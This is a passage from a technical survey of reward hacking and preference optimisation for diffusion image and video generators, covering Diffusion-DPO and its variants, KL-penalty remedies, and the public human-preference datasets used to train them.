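Training also tends to amplify the reward model's most harmful errors. When the reward model scores a bad image too high, the policy makes more images like it, and the error affects a growing share of the output. Good images that are scored too low become less common. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general pattern. Early in training, a higher reward usually means better quality. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score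 depends mostly on superficial features that previously coincided with quality.

Changing the training algorithm does not remove this risk. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that newer methods without step-by-step policy gradients learn faster but can drift from the original distribution and exploit the reward.

### What reward hacking looks like

Hong and her co-authors compared several kinds of reward on the same generator, Janus-Pro. It builds an image from a sequence of discrete tokens instead of removing noise, so their results are better evidence about the rewards than about diffusion. They trained one version with HPS and another with Grounding DINO, an object detector that checked whether the requested objects were present. A third used ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and a fourth combined HPS with Grounding DINO.

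Each reward mostly improved the measures most similar to it. Training on HPS raised HPS and the LAION aesthetic score, but lowered the measures of whether the image showed the right objects and matched the prompt. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM steadily raised those rewards but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA, a measure of image quality. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not improve consistently under any of the rewards. The HPS run became so unstable that its measures began to collapse soon after step 1,200 of about 3,000.

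HPS led to images with over-saturated colours, and the other two rewards led to simple scenes with the objects in the centre. All three led to structural artefacts, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To find out why training did not remove these faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which one image had artefacts and the other did not. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in 53% of pairs, barely better than guessing. The LAION aesthetic score did so in 42%, so it favoured the faulty image more often. ImageReward did best among the existing models, at 68%, counting ties as half. UnifiedReward reached 65%, but it gave both images the same score in 92 of the pairs. An artefact therefore lowered the generator's reward little or not at all, and sometimes raised it.

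It is less clear how much worse the images became overall. The AI model GPT-4o rated images on a separate benchmark. Training on HPS raised the realism rating of the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro from 0.36 to 0.45. For the 7-billion-parameter version, it lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47 but raised the aesthetic rating from 0.55 to 0.65. The larger model's results fit the usual account of reward hacking better, but both models' ratings came from an AI judge.

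Similar changes occur in flow-matching models. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained FLUX.1 Dev using Flow-GRPO. With HPSv2 as the reward, the images became severely over-saturated from about step 160, although the reward kept rising. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

Their results also show why developers cannot rely on a second reward model to detect the problem. The HPSv2-trained generator's score on UniGenBench, which tests how well images follow detailed prompts, fell from 61.3 to 58.8. Yet its average PickScore, ImageReward and LAION aesthetic scores all rose slightly, although it was not trained on any of them. Reward models trained on similar human choices may all overrate bright colours, so agreement between them is weak evidence that an image is good.

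### Why the images become alike

Reward training often makes a generator's images more alike, even when each image looks good. Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024), in *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, showed this by training a diffusion model of faces with DDPO, using the LAION aesthetic score as the reward. They generated 1,000 faces before and after training from the same random seeds. The average score rose from 5.11 to 5.58, but the new faces clustered tightly around the one that had scored highest before training.

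Training against a reward model can make a diffusion model's images less varied even if the reward model is perfectly accurate, because the KL penalty is the only term in the standard objective that favours variety, and its effect weakens as its weight, β, falls. A mistaken reward makes the loss of variety worse because it can concentrate the output on a bad picture or a single colour scheme.

Barceló and his co-authors traced much of the change to the early denoising steps, which settle the overall structure of a face. When they started generation with the trained model and switched to the original one partway through, the trained model's early steps influenced the result most. They therefore added noise to a finished image up to an intermediate level and applied DDPO only to the steps from there onwards. This preserved more variety than ordinary DDPO at a similar average reward, but it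 limits how much training can improve the layout.

### Penalties for moving away from the reference model

The KL penalty is the standard protection against reward hacking, and its main drawback is that it slows learning. He and his co-authors measured this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using GenEval accuracy as the reward and HPSv3 as one of several separate checks on quality. They measured diversity as the distance between images for the same prompt in a vision model's feature space. The table shows results after 2,000 training steps.

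| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The ordinary penalty kept diversity at its original level and slightly improved HPSv3, but the model learned the task more slowly. The run with the penalty also calculated advantages without dividing by the standard deviation. Without a penalty, that change had little effect, raising HPSv3 only from 6.73 to 6.91.

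GARDO applies the KL penalty only to images whose reward looks suspicious. For each image, it calculates the share of the batch that the image beats on the training reward, then subtracts the average share it beats on ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic score. If an image beats 90% of the batch on the training reward but only 20% and 30% on the other two, the difference is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65, which suggests that its high reward may be an error. GARDO penalises the roughly 10% of images with the largest differences.

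GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy whenever the divergence passes a threshold, or after a set number of updates. This keeps the penalty from growing large enough to halt learning, but it removes any limit on how far the policy can move from the original model. Finally, GARDO multiplies the advantage of each above-average image by its distance from the most similar image in the group. Without this multiplication, GenEval accuracy was the same, but diversity fell to 19.98 and HPSv3 to 8.61.

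A counting experiment suggests that letting a model move further from its original version can help it learn new abilities. Training used prompts for one to nine objects, and testing used prompts for ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time and GARDO 38%. Standard GRPO reached 28% without a KL penalty, but only 9% with a strong one.

GARDO needs two extra reward models, which add little overhead for images, but He and colleagues leave open whether it would be practical for large video models. The main results also rely on automatic scores rather than human judges. GARDO uses two of those scores, ImageReward and the aesthetic score, to choose which images to penalise, so HPSv3 is a fairer test. On HPSv3, GARDO recovered most of the quality lost in unpenalised training but scored slightly below the original model and the run with an ordinary KL penalty.

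Even a strong KL penalty may fail if training continues long enough. In *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the video model Cosmos2.5 with a KL penalty weight of β = 0.1, 10 to 100 times the values in their other KL-penalised runs. The measured divergence levelled off midway through training, but noisy textures still appeared in later videos.

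One proposed explanation is that the penalty for departing from the reference model is calculated on samples from the current policy. As those samples become stranger, they move into regions where the reference model had little training and its predictions are unreliable. Small differences at each step can also add up to a large change over many steps.

In the worked example, a policy that produced nothing but the artefact would have a divergence of only ln 1,000, or about 6.9. A stable divergence therefore does not show that the policy has avoided bad images.

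### Changing the reward

A different approach is to make the reward itself harder to exploit. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, do this by reward flattening, which replaces an image's score with the lowest score among very similar images:

r_flat(x) = min r(x + δ), over all small changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

If an image scores highly only because of a precise pattern of pixels, a small change will remove most of its reward, while a good picture should keep its score. Checking every possible change would be impossible, so the program changes the image by one step of length ρ in the direction that lowers the reward fastest. Kim and Sim also make a similar small change to the generator's weights before calculating the update. Neither change requires retraining the reward model.

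They tested the idea on methods that follow the reward model's own gradient. On one set of prompts, AlignProp with HPSv2 as its reward lowered Stable Diffusion 1.5's PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. With flattening, PickScore rose to 21.53, and the HPS score rose further, from 24.93 to 32.02. Flattening helped a stronger method, ReFL, less, raising its PickScore from 21.96 to 22.13.

Flattening adds computation because each update needs an extra gradient and a second pass through the generator with the changed weights. A test with 17 human evaluators supported the method, but Kim and Sim consider the test too small to be conclusive. They have not yet applied flattening to policy gradients.

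Combining several reward models should help if they make different mistakes, since a flawed image would need high scores from all of them. In practice, simply adding their scores has only partly helped. Wang and his co-authors added CLIP to HPSv2 and still saw some over-saturation, and Hong and her co-authors found artefacts after combining HPS with Grounding DINO. Adding rewards can also slow progress on the main task, as He and his co-authors found when they gave 20% of the weight to ImageReward and the aesthetic score in training for accurate text.

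A reward aimed at a known fault may work better. Hong and her co-authors used about 200 labelled images to develop ArtifactReward, a set of instructions for a vision-language model to check an image for artefacts. With these instructions, the model chose the clean image in 80% of their test pairs. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised the larger Janus-Pro's realism rating from 0.47 to 0.66, while its aesthetic rating fell from 0.65 to 0.58. These ratings also came from GPT-4o.

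Ba et al. argue that fixed sums have another weakness, because the highest score a good image can earn differs between prompts. The usual loss is a constant minus the weighted rewards. The constant does not affect the gradient, so training keeps pushing the score up even when the images for a prompt are already as good as they can be.

Their method sets a separate target for each prompt. It first generates 50 images for the prompt and scores them with every reward model. It keeps the images on the Pareto frontier, meaning those for which no other image scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. Training then moves the scores of new images towards the frontier using optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible. GPT-4o regularly checks for early signs of reward hacking. If it finds any,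 the program drops the reward model responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator. Later in training, the remaining reward models can move the frontier as better images appear.

Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred the new method's images to those of the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo in 76% of comparisons, to those of a generator trained on a single weighted sum of rewards in 80%, and to those of a generator trained on the HP reward alone in only 61%. A good choice of reward model may therefore explain much of the improvement. Generating the initial images took two hours, about 12% of the training time, and each training step took 3% longer.

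Pref-GRPO uses a vision-language model to compare every pair of images in a group, rather than scoring each image separately, and rewards each image by the share of comparisons it wins. Wang and colleagues designed it to address "illusory advantage", their term for the inflation of tiny score differences when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

Win rates do not fully solve this problem. Suppose four images are almost equally good, but the model ranks them consistently. Their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Pref-GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four evenly spaced raw scores would give the same advantages, however close together the scores were. Win rates do limit the effect of one extreme score. In a group of eight, the best image can have an advantage of about 1.5 if there are no ties, compared with up to 2.6 with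 raw scores.

An experiment by Wang and his co-authors helps separate the effect of win rates from that of the new judge. Training directly on UnifiedReward scores gave 63.6 on UniGenBench. Converting the same scores into win rates gave 64.3 and greatly reduced the dark style. Using a model that compares the images directly gave 69.5. Win rates therefore helped with style, but most of the gain in following prompts came from the new judge.

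The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size. Scoring took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3 for groups of eight, and 22 seconds instead of 5 for groups of 16. People checked only Gemini 2.5 Pro, the AI judge behind UniGenBench, and did not compare the trained models' images themselves. The judge agreed with the majority of five annotators in 83% of 400 cases.

### Anchoring the generator to data

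Ye and co-authors replace the usual KL penalty with continued training on a fixed set of videos. Each update of their method, data-regularised diffusion reinforcement learning (DDRL), combines a GRPO-style reward term with the denoising loss from pretraining on a video from that set. Because this loss is calculated on ordinary videos, it does not depend on how the reference model behaves on strange ones.

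In theory, the method maximises

E[ −exp( −(r(x) − b)/β ) ] − KL( p_data ‖ p )

The average is over samples from the policy, p_data is the distribution of the dataset, and b is a constant chosen so that the final probabilities sum to 1. The KL divergence now runs from the data to the policy, so it becomes large if the policy gives very little probability to something in the dataset. This discourages loss of variety. Minimising this divergence is equivalent to minimising the ordinary denoising loss with suitable weights.

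To find the optimum, consider a small increase in the probability of one image or video. The first term changes by −exp(−(r(x) − b)/β) per unit of probability, and the second by p_data(x)/p(x). These cancel when

p(x) = p_data(x) · exp( (r(x) − b)/β )

This is the same formula as before, with the data in place of the reference model. If the artefact from the worked example never appears in the data, its probability at the optimum is zero, however high its reward. If the developer has no suitable real data and uses samples from the reference model instead, the artefact has a probability of 0.001 in the data and still has 52% of the probability at the optimum when β = 1. Synthetic data can make training more stable, but it doesn't change the optimum that training would reach if it ran to completion. The practical version of DDRL drops the exponential and uses GRPO's normalised advantages, so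 the formula describes it only approximately.

DDRL has the most extensive human evaluation of any of these remedies. In one experiment, Ye and colleagues trained the same video model for 256 rounds each with DDRL, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, which is related to Flow-GRPO but has no KL penalty. All three methods raised the reward, but only DDRL produced videos that voters preferred to the original model's. Voters consistently preferred the original model's videos to those from the other two methods.

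A larger comparison covered two model sizes, two rewards, and videos generated from either text or a starting image. Voters preferred DDRL to the original model, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO in all 24 comparisons, by between 3 and 23 percentage points. DanceGRPO had a higher reward than DDRL in five of the eight settings, but voters still preferred DDRL in all five. The project collected about 10,000 votes, or at most around 400 per comparison if evenly spread. That is too few to be confident about a lead of 3 or 4 points in a single comparison, but chance is unlikely to explain the same result in all 24.

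DDRL needs a dataset of good videos, or time to generate one in advance. In return, it does not have to keep a reference model in memory and runs the networks about half as many times per sample as Flow-GRPO.

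## How can a diffusion model learn directly from pairs of images?

Diffusion-DPO trains the generator directly on human-labelled pairs of images, without a reward model. The remedies for reward hacking, by contrast, keep a learned reward and try to limit the damage from its errors. Wallace, Dang and colleagues presented Diffusion-DPO at a computer vision conference in 2024, basing it on the DPO method of Rafailov and colleagues. DPO needs the probability of a finished output, which is hard to compute for a diffusion model, and most of the derivation deals with this problem.

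### Writing the reward as a ratio of probabilities

The KL-penalised objective has the optimum p\*(x) = p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x) = β · log( p\*(x) / p_ref(x) ) + β · log Z

Apart from a constant for each prompt, an image's reward therefore depends only on how much more likely the image is under the optimal policy than under the reference model. In the earlier three-image example with β = 1, image C's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.53 and image A's falls from 0.50 to 0.18. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.97 and −1.03, which differ by 2, the same as the difference between the two images' rewards.

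Z is the same for every image made from one prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward, so Z cancels. With xʷ for the winner, xˡ for the loser and the trainable policy p_θ in place of p\*, the loss for the observed labels is

L = −E[ log σ( β · log( p_θ(xʷ)/p_ref(xʷ) ) − β · log( p_θ(xˡ)/p_ref(xˡ) ) ) ]

This is the usual loss for training a reward model, except that the score is β · log(p_θ/p_ref), which researchers call the implicit reward.

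So far the only approximation is the Bradley–Terry model. If it holds, and if the pairs are numerous and varied enough to determine the ratio for every image the policy might generate, the policy with the lowest loss is p\*, which is also the optimum for reinforcement learning on the true reward. Real datasets have far too few pairs, with too little variety, to meet the second condition.

### From finished images to single steps

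Diffusion-DPO replaces the probability of an image with the probability of a whole denoising path. As in DPOK, the KL penalty becomes an upper bound on the divergence between finished images. The algebra is otherwise the same, and Z cancels again:

L = −E[ log σ( β · E_paths[ log( p_θ(pathʷ)/p_ref(pathʷ) ) − log( p_θ(pathˡ)/p_ref(pathˡ) ) ] ) ]

The inner average runs over all the paths by which the policy could have produced each of the two images. Lai and colleagues give three reasons why nobody can train on this directly. First, a sampler runs from noise to whatever image results, and there is no efficient way to draw only the paths that end in a given image. Second, the distribution of those paths changes with the weights, which makes the gradient noisy. Third, each path has hundreds of steps, and the program would have to evaluate them under two models for both images.

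A path's log-ratio is the sum of the log-ratios of its steps, or T times their average. Because −log σ is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the loss at an average is never more than the average of the losses. For example, if a path has two steps whose scaled margins are 0 and 2, the loss at their average, 1, is 0.313, while the average of the two losses is 0.410. Training can therefore pick one random step, multiply its log-ratio by T, and minimise an upper bound on the path loss.

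That step still needs a partly noisy image to start from. Diffusion-DPO adds random noise to the finished image, as in pretraining, and treats the result as if the policy had produced it while generating that image. Unlike the previous two changes, this substitution isn't justified by an inequality, so the final loss is no longer guaranteed to bound the loss the derivation started from.

The remaining step is exact. Each denoising step is a draw from a bell curve, and both models use the same width σₜ. Let μ_q be the average slightly cleaner image, given both the noisy image and the clean one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the average log-ratio of a step as

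( ‖μ_q − μ_ref‖² − ‖μ_q − μ_θ‖² ) / (2σₜ²)

Each of these distances is proportional to an error in predicting the noise. The loss becomes

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( −βT·ωₜ · ( Δʷ − Δˡ ) ) ]

Δ = ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, c)‖² − ‖ε − ε_ref(xₜ, t, c)‖²

Δ is the policy's error minus the reference model's error on the same noisy image, so it is negative where the policy has improved on the reference model. The weight ωₜ should follow from the noise schedule, but most implementations set it to a constant as a final approximation.

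One update on a pair takes little compute. The program adds the same level of noise to both images, runs the policy and the reference model on each, and compares the four denoising errors. Unlike DDPO, it doesn't need to generate any images.

### How the winner can get worse

Suppose βT = 200, the weight is 1, and the reference model's error is 0.100 on both images. Before training, the policy has the same errors as the reference model, so the loss is log 2, or 0.693.

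| Policy | Error on winner | Error on loser | Δʷ − Δˡ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Winner better, loser worse | 0.098 | 0.103 | −0.005 | 0.313 |
| Both worse | 0.103 | 0.108 | −0.005 | 0.313 |
| Both better | 0.092 | 0.097 | −0.005 | 0.313 |

In the second row, 200 × 0.005 = 1, and −log σ(1) = 0.313. The last two rows have the same loss because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. In the third row, the policy has become worse at denoising the winner, which usually means it has become less likely to produce that image, yet the loss has fallen by more than half.

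Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Diffusion-SDPO* when they tracked the errors on winners and losers while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO. The margin widened as intended, but both errors rose, and over 2,000 steps the images developed over-saturated colours and odd textures. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports a similar problem in language models, where DPO lowers the likelihood of both chosen and rejected replies, on test data as well as in training.

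The error on the winner can't fall below the part of the noise that no network could predict, but the error on the loser can grow indefinitely. Raising the loser's error is therefore the easier way to widen the margin, and this also affects the winner because the model uses the same weights for both images.

Fu and his co-authors work out when this does harm. Let gʷ and gˡ be the gradients of the two errors, and let λ be the weight on the loser. A small update of size η changes the winner's error by about

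−η · ( ‖gʷ‖² − λ · gʷ·gˡ )

If gʷ has length 1, gˡ has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, then gʷ·gˡ = 1.6. With λ = 1, the winner's error rises by 0.6η. It stays level or falls only if λ is at most 1/1.6 = 0.625. Diffusion-SDPO ("safeguarded" DPO) estimates this limit at every step and shrinks the loser's gradient accordingly, with a tunable safety margin. Calculating the limit exactly made each training step 72% slower, so the method estimates it from the network's outputs, which adds almost no computation. The guarantee that the winner's error won't rise is therefore only approximate, but in the paper's runs that error dropped early and stayed low.

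Wang and her co-authors point out a related weakness, which is that making the prediction for a loser worse doesn't determine what the policy will produce instead. They trained a small diffusion model on points around a circle in 32-dimensional space, where the circle represented the set of natural-looking images. They labelled points on the right half as winners and points on the left half as losers. Diffusion-DPO moved the samples to the right, but many of them left the circle. Their own method, APO, penalises errors more heavily in directions where the reference model's prediction changes sharply, since those directions tend to lead away from realistic images. They report an average win rate above 60% against existing methods.

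### Pairs from other models

Most of this research uses Pick-a-Pic v2, the public set of about 851,000 image pairs covering 58,960 prompts. According to *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, the images come from a test version of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and from Dreamlike, a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. Researchers use the pairs to train the standard Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL.

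This creates two mismatches. First, the pictures may come from another model. Under heavy noise almost all images look alike, so the policy might well pass through the noised version of such a picture when sampling. Under light noise most of the picture is visible, and it may be one the policy would hardly ever draw. Training on it then corrects the network on inputs it rarely meets when sampling, and any benefit to the policy's own images depends on how well the correction generalises. Second, the training program adds fresh noise even to pictures the policy made, so the noised picture used in training is generally not a state from the path that produced the original.

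In *SDPO*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested the first mismatch by training the video model CogVideoX-2B on pairs in which the winner always came from HunyuanVideo, a much stronger model. The labels were correct, but the probabilities the model assigned to winners and losers fell together, with little gap between them early in training.

Diffusion-DPO can still fail when the pairs come from the model being trained. In the main experiment, people ranked videos made by CogVideoX-2B, which gave 10,000 pairs. Training the model on these pairs raised its score on VBench, an automatic benchmark of video quality, from 80.91 to 81.16 after 500 steps, but by 1,000 steps the score had fallen to 67.28. The pairs matched the model's output only at the start of training, and the loss still allowed the model to get worse at reproducing the preferred videos.

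### Keeping the real denoising path

D3PO, from Yang, Tao and colleagues, avoids both mismatches by using images from the current policy and storing every intermediate state. When a person prefers one image to another, training treats each step that produced the preferred image as better than the corresponding step for the other. D3PO compares the actual step probabilities under the policy and the reference model, so it needs no forward noising. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) identifies this choice of states as the main difference between D3PO and Diffusion-DPO. As before, the drawback is that people must judge newly generated images.

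Both methods apply the preference between two finished images to every denoising step, so they have the same credit-assignment problem as GRPO. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that the better image at one step may be the worse one at another. It therefore reintroduces a reward model, using a diffusion model to judge the partly noisy images.

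Recovering the path takes less computation in flow-matching models, because with their usual sampler the starting noise determines the path, and in rectified-flow models the path is nearly straight. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, therefore store the starting noise with each image. Their method, PNAPO, estimates each intermediate state with the usual flow-matching mix of image and noise, but uses the image's real starting noise instead of an unrelated sample. The loss compares errors in predicting the velocity instead of the noise. The remaining mismatch comes from the bend in the real path and the policy's drift from the model that made the images.

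PNAPO also uses a small β for pairs with a small difference in quality, and it halves β over the course of training. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, PNAPO raised the GenEval score from 0.68 to 0.73, compared with 0.69 for Diffusion-DPO. Training took 20.8 GPU-hours instead of 249.6.

Only part of that gain comes from tracking the noise. In a test on FLUX.1 Dev, Diffusion-DPO scored 30.84 on HPSv2.1. Adding the stored noise raised the score to 31.08, adjusting β without the stored noise raised it to 30.96, and doing both raised it to 31.71. HPSv2.1 was also used to label the training pairs, so it is a poor independent check, and GenEval is better evidence.

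PNAPO is limited evidence about learning without a reward model, because its labels came from one. Public datasets of human choices don't include the starting noise, so Lu and colleagues generated two new images for each of 20,000 prompts and used HPSv2.1 to pick the winners. People could judge such images instead, but someone would have to pay for the new labels. HPSv2.1 also supplied the quality differences that set β. ArenaPO (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Arena as Offline Reward*) estimates such differences from human labels alone.

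### Changing the objective

Other repairs keep the public pairs and the added noise, and change what the loss asks for.

DSPO treats preference training as score matching. The score is the direction in which a noisy image should move to become more probable, and a diffusion model's noise prediction estimates it up to scale. Preference training then has the same kind of target as pretraining. Fu and his co-authors note that DSPO gradually gives more weight to the winner. They saw the winner's error drift upwards with Diffusion-DPO and DMPO but not with DSPO.

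Divergence minimisation preference optimisation (DMPO) changes the direction of the divergence. According to its paper, Diffusion-DPO approximately minimises KL(p\* ‖ p_θ), which is large when the trained policy p_θ neglects anything the optimal policy p\* would produce, so the trained policy spreads out to cover everything. DMPO instead minimises KL(p_θ ‖ p\*), which penalises the trained policy for producing things the optimal policy would not. In a two-dimensional test with preferred points split 60 to 40 between two groups, Diffusion-DPO spread its samples widely, while DMPO concentrated them on the larger group. For images, DMPO could therefore give more reliable but less varied results.

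For a single pair, let u be the scaled margin, −βT·ωₜ · (Δʷ − Δˡ). DMPO's loss is

σ(u) · log( σ(u)/(1 − α) ) + σ(−u) · log( σ(−u)/α )

where α is a small constant. The Diffusion-DPO loss, −log σ(u), keeps falling as u grows. This one is lowest at u = log((1 − α)/α), which is about 4.6 for α = 0.01, so it stops rewarding a wider margin beyond that point. It still depends only on the margin. The three trained policies in the table of errors would have equal losses under DMPO too, which fits the upward drift that Fu and his co-authors observed. The theory also assumes that the pairs come from the reference model, and the Pick-a-Pic pairs do not.

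MaPO removes the reference model. In *Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models Without Reference*, Hong, Paul and colleagues (2026) argue that staying close to the original generator is a handicap when the aim is something it rarely produces, such as a new artistic style. Their loss directly widens the likelihood margin between the preferred and rejected images. They report that the advantage over DPO grows with the distance between the target and the reference, and that training takes 15% less time. But a crowded street is harder to denoise than a plain wall, whichever one people prefer. The reference error in Diffusion-DPO also corrects for this difference in difficulty, and MaPO loses that correction by removing the reference model.

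Two teams compared these methods after training on Pick-a-Pic v2. The table shows average ImageReward scores on prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark. The teams' settings differ, so only numbers within a column are comparable.

| Method | SD 1.5, Fu and colleagues | SD 1.5, DMPO paper | SDXL, Fu and colleagues | SDXL, DMPO paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | −0.05 | −0.12 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
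| Diffusion-DPO | 0.17 | 0.13 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| Diffusion-DPO with safeguard | 0.62 | – | 1.03 | – |
| DSPO | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.01 | 0.74 |
| DMPO | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| MaPO | 0.33 | – | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Ordinary training on winners | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, every method meant to repair Diffusion-DPO beats it by a wide margin, but ordinary training on the winning images alone does about as well as the best of them. Many of the winners came from a stronger model, so the gain may come largely from imitating better images and little from the comparisons. SDXL has less to gain from imitation, and there the losing images seem to help, since Diffusion-DPO clearly beats training on the winners in both teams' results. On SDXL, the repairs add little, and DSPO and MaPO do worse than Diffusion-DPO.

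DMPO's advantage also depends on who ran the experiment. The DMPO paper reports a score of 0.64 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and people in its user study preferred DMPO's images to those of every rival method. Fu and his co-authors had no official code, so they wrote their own version and got 0.32. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the DMPO paper reports only a small lead over Diffusion-DPO, 1.287 to 1.278. All of these scores come from a learned reward model, so they may miss flaws that the model doesn't detect.

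### Choosing the steps

Importance-sampled DPO, which its developers call SDPO (no relation to Diffusion-SDPO), keeps the added noise but measures how badly it misrepresents the policy. For each training step it computes

w(t) = p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) / q(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, x₀)

The numerator is the probability of the step under the policy, and the denominator is its probability under the noising process, given the clean image. A low value means the policy would be unlikely to take the step.

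Yang and his co-authors found that the middle steps were the most useful for learning. At steps 500 to 600 of 1,000, the probabilities of winners and losers separated steadily. At steps 0 to 100 they fluctuated and often fell together, and at steps 900 to 1,000 they rose together with little difference between them. A simpler version of the method multiplies each step's loss by w(t), clipped to stay near 1. The full version uses a clipped inverse of w(t) inside the loss, which is designed to favour raising the winner's probability over lowering the loser's.

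After 1,000 steps on CogVideoX-2B, importance-sampled DPO scored 81.68 and the simpler version 81.46, while Diffusion-DPO fell to 67.28. The gap with Diffusion-DPO had been small after 500 steps, 81.53 against 81.16, so the main benefit on this benchmark is preventing collapse. Human evaluation favoured importance-sampled DPO more strongly. Annotators ranked four videos for each of 200 prompts, and placed it first 67% of the time, the simpler version 29%, and Diffusion-DPO and the original model together 4%.

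Choosing good steps doesn't remove the underlying problem. When Yang and colleagues restricted Diffusion-DPO to steps 400 to 700, it scored higher and trained for longer before collapsing, but it still collapsed.

Researchers also disagree on which steps deserve more weight. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) found that implicit rewards are much smaller at the noisy start of generation, where the layout takes shape. They sample those steps more often and give them more weight so that training doesn't neglect composition. Kang and Lim's team worked with images and the other team with video, and neither tested the other's recommendation.

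### Updating the reference model

Kang and his co-authors also updated the reference model during training by copying the current policy into it. As with a reward model's loss, the gradient shrinks as the preferred image's margin over the rejected one grows, so pairs that the policy already separates well have almost no further effect. Because the margins are measured relative to the reference model, copying the policy resets them all to zero, and learning resumes.

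Resetting the reference model to the current policy every 32 updates left Stable Diffusion 1.5 unable to generate plausible images. Kang and colleagues suggest that the reference model changes along with the policy until it no longer constrains it. Repeated resets also remove the natural limit on the error for the losing image, because the margin returns to zero each time and can widen again.

Their solution is to limit how far the reference model can move. The program periodically compares the denoising errors of the current reference and the original model on a few winning images. Once the difference passes a threshold, the reference stays frozen. GARDO's reference updates have no such limit.

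With this change and the new step weights, Diffusion-DPO's average win rate against the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose from 69.4% to 78.8% on Pick-a-Pic prompts, as measured by five automatic scores. DSPO gained much less, from 76.9% to 77.5%. Ordinary training on the winning images reached 76.8%, two percentage points below the improved Diffusion-DPO.

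## What do paired human labels cost, and can cheaper comparisons replace them?

Diffusion-DPO needs no reward model, but it does need people to compare hundreds of thousands of images. Researchers usually avoid paying for these comparisons by reusing public preference datasets. The four in wide use are Pick-a-Pic, ImageRewardDB, and the second and third versions of the Human Preference Dataset (HPDv2 and HPDv3).

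### Where the labels come from

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected comparisons from volunteers through a website that generated two images for any prompt a visitor typed. The visitor chose one or declared a tie, and a new image replaced the rejected one, until the visitor changed the prompt. The team found users through social media and banned accounts that judged implausibly fast. By the time the paper was published, 6,394 people had made 968,965 choices. For version 2 of the dataset, *FestDPO* (2026) lists Stable Diffusion 2.1 as a third source of images, alongside SDXL and Dreamlike.

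Volunteers are cheap and know what they wanted from their prompts, but their choice of prompts also determines what the dataset covers. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) found in *Human Preference Score v2* that 34.9% of the entries in the first Pick-a-Pic used prompts that occurred more than 50 times, although these made up only 4.7% of distinct prompts.

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) worked with a professional annotation company. Its annotators ranked four to nine images per prompt, all taken from DiffusionDB, a public collection of Stable Diffusion prompts and images. Inspectors checked every annotation and sent back the invalid ones. The work took two months and produced 136,892 comparison pairs for 8,878 prompts.

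For HPDv2, Wu and his co-authors hired 50 labellers and seven checkers, rejecting 39% of applicants. To get more variety than Stable Diffusion alone could give, they used nine generators and added real photographs. They also used ChatGPT to rewrite the prompts from DiffusionDB, about 15% of which named the same illustrator.

HPDv3 had the strictest labelling procedure. According to *HPSv3* (2025), applicants for annotation work had to match the choices of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs, and between 9 and 19 people judged each pair. The developers trained only on pairs with confidence above 95%, and added choices that Midjourney users had made on Discord.

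| Dataset | Pairs | Source of images | Who judged | Published agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | 851,293 | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike, SDXL test versions | Volunteers | Outsiders matched the user's choice 68% of the time (first version) |
| ImageRewardDB | 136,892 | DiffusionDB | Paid annotators | 65% between two annotators |
| HPDv2 | 798,090 | Nine generators, photographs | Paid annotators | 62% to 93%, depending on the generators compared |
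| HPDv3 | 1.17 million | 14 generators, photographs | Screened annotators, Midjourney users | 80% among the artists who set the entry test |

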